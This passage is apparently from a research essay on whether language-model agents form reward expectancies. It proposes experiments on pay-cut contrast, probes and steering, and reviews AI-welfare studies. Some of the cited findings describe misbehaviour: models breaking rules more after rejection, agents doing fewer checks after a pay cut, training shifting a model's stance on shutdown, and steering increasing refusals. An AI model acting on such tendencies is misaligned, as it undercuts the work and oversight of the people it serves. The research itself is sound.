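If contrast comes from the agent playing an ordinary worker, giving it a different role should change the contrast. The instructions could tell both the agent and the control group to play a bookkeeper who never minds losing anything. If the agent's messages stay cheerful after the reward is cut but it still does less checking than the control group, the role would be affecting what the agent writes but not how hard it works. That would be hard to explain if the whole reaction were a performance.

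If contrast disappeared, the result would be less clear. The instruction might have removed the only source of the reaction, or it might have overridden a reaction the agent would otherwise have had, as a person can decide to ignore a loss. The agent's forecasts of the next payment would help, because an agent that still forecasts 32 credits just before the cut represents the coming reward, even if it doesn't react when the reward falls short.

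The experimenter can't assume that a model will take on the character. Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make Gemma calmer by showing it 32 examples of calm replies to complaints about failure, but it expressed more negative feeling. Perhaps the complaints had more influence than the replies. A third group could play someone devastated by any loss, to show how large a drop in effort role-play can produce. If that group still ran as many checks as the controls, role-play would be unlikely to explain contrast in an agent with no assigned character.

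If a model is role-playing, its reaction may also vary between repeated runs. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. A model may likewise not have settled on how its character will react to a pay cut, so one copy might write a hurt reply to the first small payment and another a cheerful one. If the character's reaction determines how hard the model works, the copies that wrote hurt replies should run fewer checks than the others.

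The closest evidence is slightly against this, since the level of frustration judged to be in Gemma's replies didn't predict rule-breaking. But that experiment didn't involve a change in reward, and breaking a rule is different from putting in less effort.

Unlike the object in the guessing game, the expected payment is nearly determined by the record. After twelve payments of 32 credits, almost every copy should forecast 32, even if the copies then react very differently. Asking many copies for both forecasts and reactions can therefore distinguish a stable expectation from a performance that varies between copies.

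### Patterns that stories leave out

Stories often mention that someone had got used to good pay. They rarely specify how much less a cut matters after two good payments than after twelve. The running average from the coding-agent example does give an answer. With α at a quarter and a starting value of zero, the expected payment after *n* payments of 32 credits is

Vₙ = 32 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ)

| Payments of 32 before the cut | Expected payment | Shortfall when 4 arrives |
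|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 17.9 |
| 12 | 31.0 | 27.0 |

If the drop in effort is proportional to the shortfall, a cut after two payments should cause 37 per cent of the drop that follows a cut after twelve, and a cut after four should cause 66 per cent. An agent that only plays a disappointed worker has less reason to produce this curve. But textbooks contain the formula, and a model that has learned it might apply it. The experimenter should ask for third-person forecasts at each number of payments and check whether they follow the same curve.

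A stricter test uses each agent's own forecast of its pay. The experimenter gives agents irregular payment histories so that they come to expect different amounts, then asks each agent for its forecast in a copy of the context that is later discarded. All the agents then receive 4 credits. If an agent's effort drops more when its forecast exceeds the payment by more, a general idea of how people react to pay cuts is not enough to explain the drop. Forecasts will be closely related to average past pay, so some histories should have the same average but different trends.

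### Taking the descriptions out of the training text

The most direct test of the imitation explanation is to train a model on text that contains nothing about disappointment. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, discusses a similar condition in Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner's test for consciousness. A system's descriptions of consciousness are much weaker evidence if it has learned from people discussing the subject. Chalmers asks whether anyone could build a language model that describes features of consciousness without having been trained on such discussions.

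Removing the published experiments from the training data would be fairly easy, because they share a small vocabulary and a classifier could find most of them. Removing every description of a person reacting to a loss would be much harder, because these run through fiction, history and everyday conversation, and indirect traces would remain in text about strikes and resignations. A filter strong enough to remove them all might also remove much of what the model needs to understand payment at all. Contrast in a model trained on the filtered data would therefore be strong evidence against imitation, but its absence would be only weak evidence for imitation, since the model might not understand payment.

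An experimenter could run a smaller version now by training a model entirely on generated text games, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did, but writing the games so that the players' effort depends only on the current payment. A model that showed contrast after this training could not have copied it. The model would more likely show no contrast, though, because the games would give it no reason to form an expectancy, and we would learn little about commercial agents from that result.

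Adding text to a model's training data is far easier than removing it. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Gemma on 15,172 invented documents that presented early failures as normal, which reduced the extra rule-breaking that rejection caused. Descriptions of failure can therefore change how a model responds to it, as the imitation hypothesis predicts. But a model that has learned that early attempts usually fail should also expect less from them, so reward expectancy could also explain the result.

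Giving the model documents that report workers putting in more effort after a pay cut could separate imitation from reward expectancy. The documents would contain nothing about how likely a cut is, so they would change what the model has read about people's reactions but not what it should expect to earn. If the model then worked harder after a cut, imitation would be the better explanation. If its effort still fell, the documents would have failed to change its reaction, and it would be worth checking whether its forecasts for other workers had changed.

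### Does imitation need an expectancy?

The imitation hypothesis does not rule out a reward expectancy. To write a disappointed sentence after the thirteenth payment but not after the twelfth, a model has to detect that the thirteenth was lower than the earlier payments led it to expect. If it does this by forecasting 32 and comparing that forecast with the actual payment of 4, it is using an expectancy to imitate disappointment.

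*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) defines mimicking a capacity as reproducing its outward signs without the mechanism it is ordinarily thought to require. By this definition, a model that forecasts a reward, compares it with the payment and then plays a disappointed worker isn't mimicking an expectancy, though it may be mimicking disappointment.

A model could imitate human reactions without forecasting payments. Like the robot patient, which turns pressure into a pained face, it could follow a simple rule and react whenever a payment is smaller than the one before. An experiment with a regular pattern of payments could detect this. Suppose payments repeat in the order 8, 16, 32 until the agent's forecasts show that it has learned the pattern. Then, on one round, the third payment is 16. This is 16 credits less than the expected amount but no smaller than the previous payment,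 so the rule predicts no reaction. The rule also predicts a reaction each time the pattern returns from 32 to 8, when an agent that had learned the pattern would not be surprised.

Even if the agent passes this test, it would be unclear whether the expectancy guides the agent's own behaviour or that of a character it is writing. A novelist can work out that a heroine expects a letter, and describe her dismay when none comes, without expecting a letter or changing any plans of their own. A model writing about a disappointed bookkeeper could compute the bookkeeper's expectancy in the same way.

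One question is whether the model computes an expected reward and compares it with the actual one. A separate question is whether the result guides the agent's own choices or only the words of a character. To test the second, an experimenter could have an agent write a fictional bookkeeper's diary between its own tasks. In some runs, the bookkeeper's pay falls from 32 to 4 while the agent's reward stays the same, and in others the agent's reward falls while the bookkeeper's pay stays the same. If the agent makes fewer checks only when its own reward falls, writing about someone else's disappointment is not enough to change its effort. If it makes fewer checks in both cases, the reaction may have more to do with the mood of the text than with the agent's rewards.

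When a model acts through tools, a performance is harder to distinguish from the agent's own behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a dialogue agent "doesn't act *for itself*", but they accept that the distinction starts to look moot once role-play has real effects. An agent that runs four checks instead of six has done less work, whether or not it was in character. If a lasting character forms expectations from the agent's own payments, and those expectations govern its choices, then all four conditions for an expectancy are met, and role-play only describes how training produced the expectancy.

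Agreement between words and choices doesn't settle which of these is happening. Tagliabue and Dung argue that if several independent measures agree across many conditions, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. They found a fair amount of agreement between the topics models named as favourites and the rooms where the models spent their time. But a well-written character would also choose what it says it likes. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they must assume the choices reflect the model's goals and not, for example, a tendency to please people.

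### Can training create or remove the evidence?

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit*. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for claims made without regard for whether they are true. They take no position on whether AI systems could have states that matter morally, but argue that we can't find out with present methods, for two connected reasons.

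First, developers shape both the system and the signs others would use to judge its welfare, so ordinary training can create or remove any of those signs. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained a leading model on about 600 questions and answers asserting that it was conscious. Its preferences then shifted on 20 subjects that the training had not mentioned, including shutdown and the privacy of its thoughts. A single system prompt could produce similar effects. An evaluator can also choose indicators that a given model already meets, or ones that it lacks.

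Second, nothing outside the measurement reveals when a welfare score is wrong. By contrast, when fraud-detection software in Michigan wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, a lawsuit and settlement forced changes to it. Using several measures doesn't solve the problem, according to Xiao and colleagues. Training can change all of a model's measures at once, whereas a coached person can't make their hormones, brain activity and behaviour all support the same false story.

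Jhaveri and colleagues reply by making a weaker claim. What they call functional welfare exists only insofar as it helps to explain and predict behaviour, so their measures don't have to detect a further hidden feeling. If training removes one sign and leaves the model's other dispositions alone, they conclude that there was no such state to begin with. If training changes all of the dispositions together, it has changed the model's functional welfare. They propose three tests:

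- Do independent measures move together?
- Does the state predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it?
- Does a retrained model still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation?

Gemma only partly passed the first two tests, and its retrained versions passed the third. That result doesn't rule out role-play, because retraining could have given the model a calmer character to play.

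The first test works less well for expectancies than for welfare. An agent trained to sound calm might forecast 32 credits, receive 4, reply cheerfully and run fewer checks. Its tone would not match its drop in effort, but it would still meet the four conditions. Jhaveri and colleagues' rule that a state was never there if training can remove one sign of it would wrongly imply that this agent had no expectancy.

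Xiao and colleagues are right that a developer could train an agent to cut back after a smaller payment or to carry on as before, so contrast in one model reveals little about models with different training. Contrast can still be evidence of an expectancy, even if training produced it. Evolution shaped the reactions of rats, and rats still have expectancies. Likewise, if training gives a model a process that forecasts rewards and compares the forecasts with what arrives, the model has an expectancy. But training could instead install a shortcut, such as a rule to cut back after smaller payments, which is why the test with a repeating pattern matters.

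Their second reason is weaker against expectancies, because a forecast can be checked against the next payment. An experimenter could test the forecasts by putting the agent's credits at stake. After the twelfth task, the agent gets its first chance to buy a ticket that costs 10 credits and doubles the next payment. The ticket earns a profit of 22 credits if the next payment is 32 and loses 6 if it is 4. Agents that have earned 32 per task should therefore buy it, and agents that have earned 4 should not. A habit of buying tickets could not explain the difference, since neither group has seen one before. A model might be imitating a shrewd buyer, but it would still need to forecast the payment.

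This check tests only the forecast, not what follows a shortfall. Whether the shortfall is aversive is closer to the kind of question Xiao and colleagues have in mind. An agent that pays to leave Harbour reveals something about its choices, and a state that predicts such choices in new settings would be enough for Jhaveri and colleagues. But a developer could train an agent to leave any workspace where its pay had fallen, and that agent's later payments to leave would not show whether staying had been bad for it.

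## Can measurements inside the model show an expectancy?

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent forecasts its reward or only compares each reward with earlier ones after reading it. Either kind of agent could run fewer checks after its reward is cut. An agent might also register the shortfall but work as hard as before, in which case its effort wouldn't show that it had registered the change.

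Researchers can look inside the model for a forecast of reward. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list layer by layer before it predicts what comes next. A probe estimates a quantity, such as expected reward, from the activations. In steering, researchers shift the activations along a chosen direction and observe how the output changes. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly study models whose weights are public.

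An internal signal would be good evidence of a reward expectancy if it passed four tests:

1. It is present before the payment arrives.
2. It grows with the reward the agent has learned to expect, so it is higher after twelve payments of 32 credits than after twelve of 4.
3. When the payment arrives, a difference signal reflects how far it falls short of the expected amount.
4. Altering the expectancy signal changes the contrast effect, while the model still reads the payment correctly.

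Without the last test, a researcher might find information that the model holds but doesn't use. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in grid worlds described in text and found that the agents often represented their situation and the value of their options more reliably than their behaviour reflected. The agent must also read the payment correctly, because if steering made it misread 4 credits as 32, contrast would disappear whether or not the agent had an expectancy.

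### A prediction-error signal in Llama

Demircan and colleagues reported the first evidence of this kind in 2024. Besides the grid task described earlier, they had Llama 3 70B play a two-step game. In each round, the model chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange but earned no points. It then chose left or right again and received points that depended on both choices. Llama played 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds, and often found the best route. The smaller 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

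The running average from the coding-agent example can't explain success at this game, because the first choice never pays anything. Temporal-difference learning solves the problem by letting the value of the second step count towards the first. The prediction error, δ, and the update are

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. When nothing follows the action, the middle term is zero and the rule is the same as the running average.

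Suppose a player goes right, finds the orange and then goes left in each of three rounds, earning 8 points in the first two rounds and 1 in the third. All values start at zero. This example uses α = 0.5 and γ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple; Demircan and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.99.

| Round | Error on finding the orange | Error on getting the points | New value of going right | New value of then going left |
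|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 + 4 − 0 = 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 + 6 − 2 = 4 | 1 − 6 = −5 | 4 | 3.5 |

In the third round, finding the orange produces a positive error even though it earns nothing, because the player has learned that points usually follow. The single point then produces an error of −5. For a player that had earned 1 point in every round, the same point would produce an error of +0.25. A test for contrast relies on this kind of difference in error between players with different reward histories.

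Demircan and colleagues looked for such errors in Llama using sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained one for each of Llama's 80 layers and included games in which the points or routes changed midway, since those changes should cause large errors. A feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error.

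That correlation accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. It was also the best match among many candidates, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it is. The better evidence is that with the feature switched off, Llama did significantly worse at the game and its choices looked less like those of a temporal-difference learner. Switching off the layer's worst-matching feature did not have that effect on its choices.

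The study also found features that tracked the values of actions. The researchers recorded activations at the word "pick", just before each choice, so these features were present before the reward, as the first test requires. This timing weakens the evidence for a difference signal, because the researchers did not record activations when the points appeared. They compared the feature in layer 34 with an error averaged over the last four steps, so it may reflect recent errors rather than a response to a particular reward.

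The signal may not be specific to reward either. In another task, Llama read a long sequence of words in which some words tended to follow others, and no points were involved. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with temporal-difference errors in predicting which words would come up. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, also found internal changes without reward. When they repeatedly showed six models the same pair of tokens, the internal representations of moderately similar tokens moved apart. A signal that builds up over twelve payments might therefore reflect only growing familiarity with the payment messages.

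Demircan and colleagues found that temporal-difference learning predicted Llama's choices in the game better than a simpler rule of repeating whatever it did in its best round so far. In the small grid, the two explanations made nearly the same predictions. In a larger grid with random starting points, the simpler rule did no better than chance, but Llama could still predict the other learner's moves. The researchers found similar correlations in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, although both played the two-step game less well than Llama.

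A language model could compute prediction errors. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with weights set by hand so that it performs temporal-difference updates as it reads. But a transformer can also learn from rewards in other ways. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained one on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. It stored intermediate results as it read and retrieved them when it had to decide, a strategy that didn't match standard accounts of reward learning. Good choices after a series of rewards are therefore not enough to show that a model computes prediction errors.

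### Expecting to solve a problem

More recent work looks for similar signals while a model reasons. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and found that less than 1 per cent of the numbers in a layer were enough. They call these "value neurons". About 67 per cent of the time, the score from these neurons before the model began its answer was higher for a question it would get right than for one it would get wrong.

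They also describe "dopamine neurons" in the model, named after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors. To find them, they split the model's solutions to maths problems into paragraphs and had it finish each solution many times from the end of each paragraph to estimate its chance of success at that point. If the chance fell from 80 to 20 per cent over a paragraph, the prediction error was about −0.6. A small set of neurons tracked these changes. In one example, a neuron's activity dipped just as the model made a logical mistake.

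When Xu and colleagues set the value neurons in a single layer to zero, accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2 per cent to 20.3 per cent, averaged across four layers. Accuracy was 74.6 per cent when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. Zeroing the value neurons hardly changed recall of facts. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the value neurons may have unusually large activations, in which case removing them could damage the model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to value.

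Expecting to solve a problem differs from expecting a learned reward in three ways:

- **Where it comes from.** The model gets no rewards while it works on the problem. Its confidence comes from training and from the problem itself, so it fails the first condition for an expectancy.
- **What it represents.** If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finding the mistake in an invoice, that chance is the same whether the task pays 32 credits or 4. Its expected pay is 28.8 credits in one case and 3.6 in the other.
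- **What violates it.** A dopamine neuron's activity dips when the model's own reasoning goes wrong. In a downshift experiment, the agent can do everything right and still receive less.

A signal that tracked only the chance of success should therefore be unaffected by a cut in pay.

The signal in *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) is closer to a learned reward, because the researchers built it from feedback in the context. They used 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph after the player worked out the rule, they compared Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the words that satisfied it. The resulting direction also distinguished text that satisfied a rule from text that didn't for 25 rules they had not used to build it.

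This signal rises before the next +1 arrives, as the first test requires. But the feedback was always +1 or −1, so the experiment can't show whether the signal grows with the size of a reward. The signal may only reflect the model's confidence that it has found the rule. When Jiang and colleagues raised the signal for one of the options in a user's message, the model did not choose that option more often. They interpret this to mean that the signal reflects the model's own progress rather than how desirable an option is.

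The signal affects persistence. On maths problems, it dropped just before the model changed its approach with a word such as "Wait". Steering Qwen3-8B towards low values made it backtrack more often, and steering it towards high values made it backtrack less. An agent in extinction might likewise abandon a client that has stopped paying when the signal falls, though nobody appears to have recorded it in that situation.

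### An axis of success and failure

A signal can also register that things are going badly without comparing them with the past. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several models to move through mazes made of emoji. The models received a reward for reaching one emoji, such as a ruler, and a punishment for reaching another, such as a card index. The researchers chose emoji with little emotional meaning and swapped the rewarded and punished emoji in a control experiment.

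After training, they averaged the activations for moves that led to reward and for moves that led to punishment. The two directions were nearly opposite, so they form a single axis. Steering a model towards the punishment end made it describe itself more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and backtrack excessively. Steering towards the reward end had the opposite effects. The axis also separated correct from incorrect answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, even when the model was about equally confident in them.

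Steering along this axis had the same effects on models that had not been trained on mazes, so maze training did not create it. In those models, though, the axis did not distinguish moves towards the rewarded emoji from moves towards the punished one. This is expected, since nothing had trained them to prefer either emoji. Training apparently connected the emoji to a representation of success and failure that the models already had. That training changed the models' weights, so the result doesn't show whether twelve payments in a context, which leave the weights unchanged, could make the same connection.

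Han and colleagues interpret the axis as an estimate of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals. An agent's goal can differ from the reward it expects. Suppose its instructions set a goal of 10 credits per task, but past payments lead it to expect 32. If it receives 20, it has met its goal, but its prediction error is −12. If it instead expects 4 credits and receives 6, it has missed its goal, but its prediction error is +2. An agent can also do badly on its first task, before it has any past rewards to compare with.

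A low reading on the axis after a payment of 4 credits would therefore be weak evidence of an expectancy. An agent that has always earned 4 might have the same reading, because 4 credits is a poor result for an agent trying to earn as much as possible. The same problem applies to the probes for frustration and desperation that researchers have used on models facing repeated rejection.

### The missing experiment

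None of these studies compared two agents that received the same small reward after different histories. Demircan and colleagues came closest when they changed the points midway through a game, but they did not report a comparison with games that had the later points from the start. An experimenter could make the missing comparison by recording internal signals from the high-to-low and low-to-low groups in the contrast design.

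The experimenter would first build two probes, one for expected pay and one for the size of a shortfall, using separate runs with many different payments. They would then take the main recordings just before and just after the payment for task 13, when both groups read that they have earned 4 credits. If the probe readings follow past pay, the high-to-low agents should show an expected payment of about 32 credits before the payment and a shortfall of 28 after it. The low-to-low agents should show an expected payment of about 4 and no shortfall. Groups that had earned 16 and 8 credits should show shortfalls of 12 and 4, respectively.

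| Expected pay, before the payment | Shortfall, after the payment | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in the high-to-low group | Larger in the high-to-low group | The agents forecast their pay and registered the shortfall |
| Higher in the high-to-low group | Same in both groups | They had a forecast, but there is no sign that they compared it with the payment |
| Same in both groups | Larger in the high-to-low group | They compared the payment with earlier ones only after reading it |
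| Same in both groups | Same in both groups | They had no expectancy, or the probes missed it |

If the groups' signals differed only after the payment, contrast in their behaviour could come from comparing the payment with earlier ones, without any forecast. If both signals differed but effort didn't, the agents would resemble the rats that registered a weaker sugar solution but didn't show it in their running. Contrast without a difference in either signal would suggest another cause, such as a reaction to the number 32 itself, though it could also mean that the probes were poor.

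### What a probe might really be reading

At task 13, the context still contains twelve payments of 32 credits, so a probe for expected pay might only be measuring past pay. Testing the probe on agents that know about the cut from the start can distinguish the two. If it still reads 32 in those agents, it is measuring past pay, and if it reads about 4, it is measuring expected pay.

A probe might also pick up the model's prediction of the next piece of text. Just before the amount appears, any capable model will predict "32" because the earlier messages contained it. The invented tokens from the imitation tests would help separate this prediction from an expectation of reward. Both groups should predict the word "vorn" equally strongly, so a signal that differs between them must reflect what a vorn is worth.

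Models also bring expectations about rewards from their training. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that negative rewards made models explore much more than equivalent positive ones did, which suggests that the models had learned from training text what rewards usually look like. An agent might treat 4 credits as low because of its training alone. This bias should affect both groups equally, so comparing them would remove it, but a measurement from a single agent would still include it.

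### Changing the signal without changing the payment

The experimenter could test whether the signal affects behaviour by steering it. After a high-to-low agent finishes its work on task 13, the experimenter lowers its expected-pay signal to the level of an agent that has always earned 4 credits, keeps it there while the agent reads the payment message, and stops steering before task 14. If the signal causes contrast, the difference of 1.9 checks in the earlier worked example should shrink towards zero. Raising the signal in a low-to-low agent should reduce its checks, even though the agent has never earned more than 4 credits.

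The experimenter would then ask a discarded copy of each agent what it earned for tasks 12 and 13. A steered high-to-low agent should still answer 32 and 4. If it answers wrongly, the steering has changed how it read the amounts as well as what it expected.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) shows that steering a model can affect its later choices even when the text stays the same. Each model wrote short passages about two meaningless zones, with names such as K7 and M2. The researchers then had the model reprocess the finished text, steering it in a positive or negative direction only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before the model chose between the zones. The more positive the steering, the more the model favoured that zone. Random directions had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven models tested.

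This is possible because a model stores its computations for earlier text and reuses them when it processes later text, so a change made during the payment message could still affect the next task. But the agent can also work out its usual pay again from the twelve payments in its context. When Demircan and colleagues switched off the feature that best matched the errors in the word-sequence task, similar signals quickly reappeared in later layers. If steering one layer left contrast unchanged, the agent might have rebuilt the expectation elsewhere.

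A positive result could also be misleading, because steering might reduce checks by damaging the agent's ability to do the work, as zeroing the value neurons may have damaged mathematical reasoning. The experimenter would need to steer other agents by the same amount in random directions, and confirm that all the steered agents still found the mistakes in the invoices.

Steering expected pay would be a cleaner test than steering along the functional welfare axis. According to the forum post *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, functional welfare combines detecting failure with reacting to it, so pushing a model towards the success end of the axis may make it believe that it has succeeded. A steered agent might then work as hard as the controls because it judged 4 credits to be a good result, even if it reported the amount correctly.

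Even a signal that passed all four tests might not be about the agent's own reward. When Berg and Kaiser changed the passages to describe another person's visit, the hidden effect on the model's choice was about as large. Steering had an equal effect on the model's predictions of what someone who had never visited either zone would choose. The models seem to have stored the change as a fact about the zone, relevant to anyone choosing, rather than as a record of their own visit.

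An expected-pay signal could likewise represent the client's rate of 32 credits, whoever does the work. It would still count as an expectancy if the agent used it to predict its own pay. The fictional bookkeeper's diary could show whether the signal is specific to the agent's own expected pay, because such a signal should not change when only the bookkeeper's pay falls.
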